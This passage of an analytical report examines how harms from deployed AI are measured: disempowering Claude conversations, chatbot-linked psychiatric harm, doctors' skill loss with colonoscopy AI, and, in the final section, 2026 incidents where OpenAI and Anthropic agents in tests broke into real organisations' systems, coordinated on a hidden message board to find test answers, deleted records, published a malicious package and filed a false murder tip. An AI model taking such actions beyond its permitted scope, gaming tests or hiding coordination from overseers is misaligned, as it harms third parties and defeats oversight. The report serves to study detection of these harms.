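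It can, however, improve the software that looks for known harms. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers' results with a separate score for how concerning each cluster of conversations was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Similar false alarms tend to occur together, so correcting a few patterns can noticeably lower the false-alarm rate.

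### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio and classifiers for specific problems to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

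| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or presents invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
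| Action distortion | The user leaves some significant decisions to the AI | The user leaves many decisions to it, in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

Moderate cases were much more common than severe ones. To study the patterns, the team grouped conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion (7,200, or about 0.5% of the whole sample), value judgments (7,883, about 0.5%) and actions (13,172, about 0.9%). About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential in one or more of these categories, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

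In the cases of reality distortion, Claude rarely made things up outright. More often it agreed too readily with what the user already believed, such as that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In cases of action distortion, some users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written, then later told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

The rates are less precise than they look. A cheaper model first removed irrelevant conversations. In tests it kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe problem, so the final count probably misses at least a tenth of them. A stronger model then rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all except the severe ones.

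Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for signs of actual reality distortion. This interval accounts only for sampling error. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations, about 40% of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The team considers its figures for actual disempowerment a likely lower bound, because people may regret something without telling Claude. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms raise the figures.

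Still, the study is more informative than OpenAI's announcement. It tests the classifiers and includes their instructions, so another company could run the same analysis on its own conversations.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for too short a time to measure a trend in them, so the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The company keeps rated conversations for longer. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

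The sharp increase came shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued gradually over several months, which suggests the new models were not the only cause. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain it either, since the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. A change in who gives ratings, and why, is harder to rule out. As with topics on Reddit, the share can rise just because something else has declined, such as complaints about faulty code after a better model comes out. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

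The study appeared in January 2026, about seven months after the sharp increase. A company could detect such a rise sooner by classifying a random sample of conversations every week and keeping only the totals. The totals would still provide a baseline after the company deleted the conversations, but it could not go back and reclassify those conversations with an improved classifier.

### High ratings for risky conversations

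Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, probably because the signs of this often included regret.

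The ratings are strong evidence against treating approval as a sign of safety. A company that reviews only the conversations that users disliked will tend to overlook people who are pleased with a false belief. A thumbs-down is more useful for finding harms that users recognise themselves. The ratings do not prove that users liked the disempowering part, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer.

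Average user approval would be a poor way to detect rare harms even if every victim complained. If a harm affects 0.1% of conversations and approval of those conversations falls from 80% to zero, average approval falls by only 0.08 percentage points. A company would learn more by asking a random sample of users, a few weeks after their conversations, whether they regretted following the chatbot's advice.

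Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will favour and whose scores developers use in training. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used the model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. Ratings used in training had contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and in this test even the preference model's broader signal failed to discourage disempowering answers, a related fault.

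### Transcripts from users

Outsiders can study conversations that users choose to share. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and one had died by suicide. The logs contained 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

The researchers labelled messages with 28 codes. One of these, for a chatbot claiming to be sentient, applied to 21.2% of chatbot messages. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged violence in a third of cases, according to the paper's summary and chart, although another passage gives 17%. The figures for suicidal and violent thoughts are based on only 69 and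 82 user messages, respectively, so a few conversations could change them considerably.

Transcripts record the order of events, which totals and surveys cannot. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues claim only a correlation. They had no comparison group of people who had similar conversations without being harmed. They also selected people who had been harmed, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is.

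Other projects collect conversations from ordinary users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* draws on the chat histories of 300 people, most of whom received $5 or more for donating them. They used the right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to obtain 138,000 conversations. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, so the study describes committed users. It found that more of them treated ChatGPT as a companion over time, which matches the trend in Reddit posts.

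Such collections are good for studying common behaviour and the quality of answers. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), for example, examines health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. But these collections are too small for studying the rarest harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a sample of 300 users would include an average of 0.2 people who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. People in a severe crisis may also be less likely to sign up for a paid study, which would lower this number further.

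### Psychiatric records

Medical records contain a clinician's assessment of the patient, which chat logs usually lack. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found matches in 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, 11 of them mainly through delusions. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

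Those 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, which happens to match OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. The match does not confirm either figure, because the Danish one covers several kinds of harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years, while OpenAI's covers possible symptoms among all users in one week. The Danish clinicians also did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they will have missed cases. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the increase in such notes to greater awareness among staff.

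Records can show whether someone was ill before using a chatbot, but they rarely include what the chatbot wrote. They also tend to describe several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors, but not the main one. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that reports like these cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

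### What would establish a cause

Even if OpenAI knew exactly how many users showed signs of psychosis each week, it would not know how many of them would have become ill without the chatbot. Illness may also lead people to use chatbots more, since someone who sleeps little and has withdrawn from friends has more time to talk to one. Linking transcripts to medical records, with patients' consent, would show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. If the illness came first, the chatbot was not the original cause, though it might still have made the illness worse.

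An experiment would be more convincing. It would be wrong to give people a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them, but a company could introduce a new safeguard to a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest. If the safeguard reduced later crises, the chatbot's earlier behaviour must have contributed to them. Each group would need about 23,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2 and 1 crises per 1,000 people. A large AI company has far more users than that, but the company would need to measure crises outside the chat, for instance through a follow-up survey. Otherwise a safeguard that only discouraged people from mentioning their problems would appear to work.

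The experiment would also have to last long enough to detect harms that develop gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users over time because privacy restrictions limited them to one conversation at a time. They therefore could not tell whether a set of conversations that each looked mildly unhealthy came from many people or from one person in serious trouble.

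### Access without surveillance

Companies currently decide what to measure, how to define it and whether to publish the result, which is the case for letting outsiders use this data. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The records would include borderline cases, which might reveal early warning signs. Moore and colleagues also ask companies to publish the results of their safety experiments whatever the outcome.

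The main objection is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and removing their names may not protect them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated histories from the same four countries as the health study, warns that a combination of life events can identify someone even after their name is removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this risk in histories from 1,057 users. Conversations also contain details about partners, relatives and colleagues, who never agreed to share anything. If users believe that strangers may read their messages, some may stop asking for help.

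A research system can also be used to monitor individuals. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. This has helped the company find networks of spam accounts whose conversations looked harmless individually. But users' privacy then depends on the company's internal rules as well as on the technology.

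False alarms make intervention riskier than measurement. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and contact users directly in the conversation. With the error rates in the earlier example, 11 of every 12 flags would be false. Statisticians can correct for this when they estimate a total, but each false alarm sent to a responder would mean that a stranger had read a private conversation for no good reason, and it would be worse if someone then called the police.

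Some proposals try to give outsiders useful evidence while limiting what they see. *How People Use ChatGPT* describes a plan to let other academics apply for part of its data under an agreement that forbids them to identify anyone or pass the data on. This is reasonable for donated histories, whose owners agreed to research, but would be harder to justify for all of a company's users without asking them.

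*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes monitoring only overall patterns, such as sudden changes in the volume of output. It rules out profiling users, following individuals between sessions and automatic enforcement, and leaves the interpretation to people. This would protect privacy well, but it would miss a person who deteriorates over several weeks, because detecting that requires linking their conversations. Skumanich and Kim have not yet tested the design on real data.

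Alternatively, an outside auditor could write the definitions and classifiers, and the company could run them on its own servers and release only the totals. The instructions that Sharma and colleagues published would be a good starting point. To check the error rates, the auditor could add invented conversations with known answers to the sample. This would estimate sensitivity fairly well but probably overestimate specificity, since few auditors would think to invent harmless conversations that a classifier might wrongly flag, such as one involving a Dungeons & Dragons character. To check specificity, a few people would still have to read some real flagged conversations, preferably from users who had given permission.

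## Skill loss among doctors who use AI: a harm nobody reports

When a doctor gets worse at a task because AI does part of it, complaints and system logs may contain no trace of the change, whereas a harmful chatbot conversation leaves a transcript. A doctor who overlooks a growth in a patient's bowel usually never finds out. The patient can't see the mistake either, and if it leads to cancer years later, they will have little reason to connect the illness with the clinic's software. While the AI is running, the clinic's results look good because the AI makes up for what the doctor misses.

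The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients are less likely to die of bowel cancer if their doctor has a higher rate, so clinics use the rate as a proxy for quality.

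Doctors would struggle to notice a change in their own adenoma detection rate. If it fell from 28% to 22%, a doctor who examined 20 patients a week would find adenomas in four or five of them instead of five or six. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Finding out whether they are right requires measuring doctors' performance without the AI.

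### What happened in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021. A trial at the centres had the software switch on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software.

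| Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. They still found about 6 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations, so they may mainly have missed less serious growths. But they found too few advanced adenomas to be sure, and the data do not rule out that this rate fell by almost half.

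The decline also varied widely among the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a decline that could easily be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the later examinations but accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall. Because the result depends so heavily on five people, it is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

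### Whether AI caused the fall

Between the two periods, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

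A bigger disruption came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations that qualified for the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. But these figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, which weakens his objection. The suspension could still have affected the detection rate, because the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find.

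The examinations with AI make this more plausible. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about a fifth, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If AI had raised the Polish doctors' original rate by the same proportion, they would have found adenomas in about 34% of the patients they examined with it. They found them in 25.3%, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without it. That is possible, but a change in the patients would produce the same pattern.

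Zhou points out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation remains a possible explanation for the fall in detection. Regression to the mean is less of a problem for the main result. It could explain why detection fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates, but not why the average across all four fell, since the researchers did not choose the centres for their high rates.

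Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wonders whether the doctors had just changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that people who rely on AI become less focused and feel less responsible when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when using AI. Whether the cause is a lost skill or a changed habit matters little to a patient whose doctor misses an adenoma, but it affects the remedy, because a doctor could probably correct a habit much faster than relearn a skill.

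Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They wrote that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

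### Contrary findings from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require laboratory tests. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

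| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a small improvement, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss, and some performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

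The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a study that removed AI completely would be the least likely to detect the effect, which would matter most in clinics that use AI every day and sometimes have to work without it.

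A Japanese hospital is a closer comparison with Poland because it installed AI in only half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies there from 2021 to 2023 and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But they could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the hospital had no group that never used AI.

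*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. It seems at least as likely that sicker patients ended up in those rooms, since nobody had assigned them at random, and the randomised trials that Zhou cites found slightly more advanced growths with AI. But the letter makes a good point that a high detection rate, which used to be evidence of a careful doctor, may only be evidence of good software when the doctor uses AI.

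### A randomised experiment with programmers

Researchers can avoid many of the problems in the Polish study by deciding at random who uses AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this at Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming exercises with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. They all then took a quiz without AI.

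The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so a random member of the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work.

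Because participants were assigned at random, talent and experience could differ between the groups only by chance, and an outside event like the Polish suspension of screening would have affected both. This makes it much safer to say that AI caused the lower scores. It is less clear that the way people used AI mattered. Four participants who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, but they chose these approaches themselves, and people who are keen to learn may ask more about concepts.

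The programmers in the experiment failed to learn something new, so the result is more relevant to trainee doctors than to the doctors in the Polish study, who may have lost a skill they had had for decades. The experiment lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up on their next project or fallen further behind over several years. To find out, someone would have to randomise workplaces and keep measuring for years.

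In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to enforce the rule. The automatic switch in the Polish centres was better than relying on people's honesty.

### Tracking performance without AI

The last examination in the Polish study took place on 9 March 2022, and the results appeared 41 months later, in August 2025. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had warned about deskilling in 2019. A clinic that planned for this risk could detect a fall in its doctors' skills within months.

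Anyone tracking skill loss first has to decide which skills are worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that doctors trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to. Some skills that AI replaces will probably become obsolete too. Doctors still need to be able to spot growths themselves, because software can fail or miss things, and they may move to a clinic that does not have it.

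The clinic should record detection rates before it introduces the AI, when measuring them doesn't mean withholding it from any patient. The baseline needs to include many examinations, because even the 795 in Poland only estimate the original rate to within about three percentage points either way. Trainees who learn with AI from the start have no baseline, so the clinic would have to compare them with earlier trainees at the same stage.

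After a clinic introduces AI, the software should switch itself off on randomly chosen days, and the clinic should log whether it was on for each examination. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing results with AI separately from results without it. A combined figure can hide a loss of skill. For example, if a clinic uses AI in 90% of examinations, and its detection rate rises from 28% to 32% with AI but falls to 22% without it, the combined rate still rises to 31%.

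A comparison group helps to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes:

effect of AI = change in unaided detection at clinics with AI − change at clinics without AI.

If unaided detection fell by six points at clinics that used AI and by four at clinics that had never had it, AI would account for only two of the six points. A health system that introduces AI gradually can create a comparison group simply by choosing at random which clinics get it first.

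The US Veterans Health Administration came close to doing all this. According to a registry entry on MedPath, it already had a dashboard of each doctor's detection rates, and it allocated AI devices to hospitals at random because it could not afford them for every hospital. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without them. But the researchers had no record of which examinations used AI, so they could not measure how well doctors performed without it and had to leave the question of deskilling open. The agency has since bought devices for all its facilities, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News), so it no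 longer has a comparison group.

The veterans' study also confirms that doctors judge their own performance poorly. In a survey of users, 40% reported no effect on their own detection rate (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Some of them may have been right, but the study found similar gains among doctors at every starting detection rate.

Finally, the clinic has to decide in advance how large a fall requires action. It could use a running total, a simple form of the method (called CUSUM) with which Okumura and colleagues tracked detection. To distinguish a rate of 28% from one of 22%, staff would:

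1. start at zero;
2. add 1 point for every examination without AI in which the doctor finds no adenoma;
3. subtract 3 points for every one in which the doctor finds at least one, but never go below zero;
4. raise an alarm when the total reaches 50.

At a rate of 28%, the total tends to fall towards zero, because each examination changes it by an average of 0.72 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.12. At 22%, it tends to rise by 0.12 per examination. If the rate fell from 28% to 22%, the alarm would come after about 325 examinations on average. If nothing had changed, there would be a false alarm about once in every 5,300 examinations. Unlike the betting test for complaints, this method will eventually raise a false alarm, so after any alarm staff should first check whether the patients have changed. If they have not, the clinic could schedule more practice without AI and test again.

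This works for a whole clinic but not for a single doctor. A doctor who performs 30 examinations a year without AI and has a true rate of 28% could easily score anywhere from 12% to 44%. Recorded videos would be better for testing individuals, because every doctor can watch the same cases and one session can include a hundred growths. But videos can't test how well a doctor handles the camera, and doctors who know they are being tested will probably concentrate harder than usual.

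### The cost of switching AI off

Suppose a clinic performs 5,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 500 of them. It would detect a six-point fall in the doctors' unaided detection rate in about eight months. If AI raises detection by eight points, as in the trials that Zhou cites, about 40 patients a year would leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with AI. About six of them would have an advanced growth. With the smaller gain in the veterans' hospitals, about 25 patients a year would leave with a missed adenoma.

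These patients benefit little if the only danger is a computer failure. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of examinations, a six-point loss of skill affects only three patients a year. The case for testing is stronger if doctors who have stopped searching carefully also overlook growths that the AI misses. Dominitz and colleagues found no improvement with AI in the detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer, so doctors still have to find many of these themselves. Large health systems can also get enough data by switching AI off for a small share of examinations. The Veterans Health Administration performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so 1% of them would provide 2,400 unaided examinations, almost four times as many as the Polish researchers had after AI was introduced.

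Whether withholding AI is ethical depends on how much it helps, and the evidence is mixed. When Zhou wrote her review in 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI because too little was known about its effect on cancer. The trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* found that AI did not significantly raise the overall detection rate where doctors already had high rates, although junior doctors benefited. By contrast, GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes US records in which cancers between scheduled examinations were nearly half as common as before AI. The comparison covers different periods, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. But if AI caused most of it, routine sessions without AI would be hard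 to defend.

A clinic could run the AI but hide its output until the doctor has inspected a section of the bowel. A nurse would then reveal anything the AI had marked, and the doctor could look again. The first inspection would measure the doctor's unaided skill, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. Each examination would take longer, though, and a doctor who knew that help was coming might search less carefully than one working without AI.

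## Unintended actions by AI agents in 2026, and how late they were found

An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as opening web pages, running code or filling in forms. These actions usually leave a detailed log, unlike a doctor's declining skill, but someone has to read the log for it to help. In 2026 Anthropic took more than six months to discover one case in which its agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a test. OpenAI learned of a similar break-in only after the victim had stopped it.

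Operators miss such actions partly because they have so many logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. Spending ten minutes on each would take one person about 13 years of full-time work. The tasks are also long. The runs in which Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so one harmful step may sit among many harmless ones. The damage also occurs on someone else's computers, so the operator may see only whether the agent finished its task, while the owner of the affected system sees an intruder but not who sent it.

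### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents reached internal credentials, a database and five customer datasets that seemed related to test material, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July.

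OpenAI had a warning before its agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that staff investigating an outage in early July found that agents had compromised an internal software repository and were exchanging messages on their own board. OpenAI cleared the board, fixed the flaw by 6 July and resumed training. Within days the agents had a new board and began searching outside the company for answers to their test tasks. According to Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that the agents had worked together for months before the breach. OpenAI responded quickly to the outage, but it seems to have fixed the software flaw without stopping the behaviour that exposed it.

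Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. The company had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

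Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Axios reports that the company made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials that had come up in its own investigation. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI knew nothing until it read Hugging Face's post. Either way, Hugging Face detected the break-in four to six days after the first recorded action, and OpenAI took seven to twelve days to recognise the agents as its own. By the end of July, OpenAI had also disclosed that the agents had accessed accounts on four other public services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026).

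In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI promised tighter network controls for research, better alerts, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. It also concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a way to detect the breach but was not using it in its own research.

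### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after seeing signs that some models had reached the internet. By 24 July they had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. On 27 July they notified the affected organisations, although they were still trying to reach one when they published their findings on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the break-ins.

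The break-ins happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to get into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left the machines online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour, before the package registry's security software removed it.

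Anthropic initially missed a fourth break-in, from January, because its search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and was preparing to investigate the incidents.

Next, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of a search method. If the method detects a share s of serious incidents, and each detection is independent, its chance of finding all four is

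s⁴.

A search that detects 47% of cases would find all four about 5% of the time. Finding all four therefore rules out only detection rates below about 47%, at 95% confidence. Staff also knew about all four when they designed the search, so it may do worse on cases that nobody has seen.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing and had acted recklessly. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. This correction came six weeks after the first report. Anthropic was right to notify the victims before it understood the cause,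 because waiting would have left them exposed for longer.

Other cases became public in the following weeks. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had acted beyond the intended scope of its tests in 9 of 43 runs. These actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In September the public learned that Google's Gemini had entered three real companies' websites during a test in May. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic is the only developer known to have found its cases because of OpenAI's announcement, but its experience suggests that logs other developers have not searched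 may also contain such cases.

### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed further cases. The company's models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on a web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

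One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police web page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

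Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police had not known about the tip until then, but found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but also made the police unlikely to notice something odd and ask where the tip had come from.

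Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice versions of the website failed to load. The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic notified US officials in early October, four to five months after the first application.

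| Event (2026) | Action | Developer found it | Affected party told | Developer published it | From action to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
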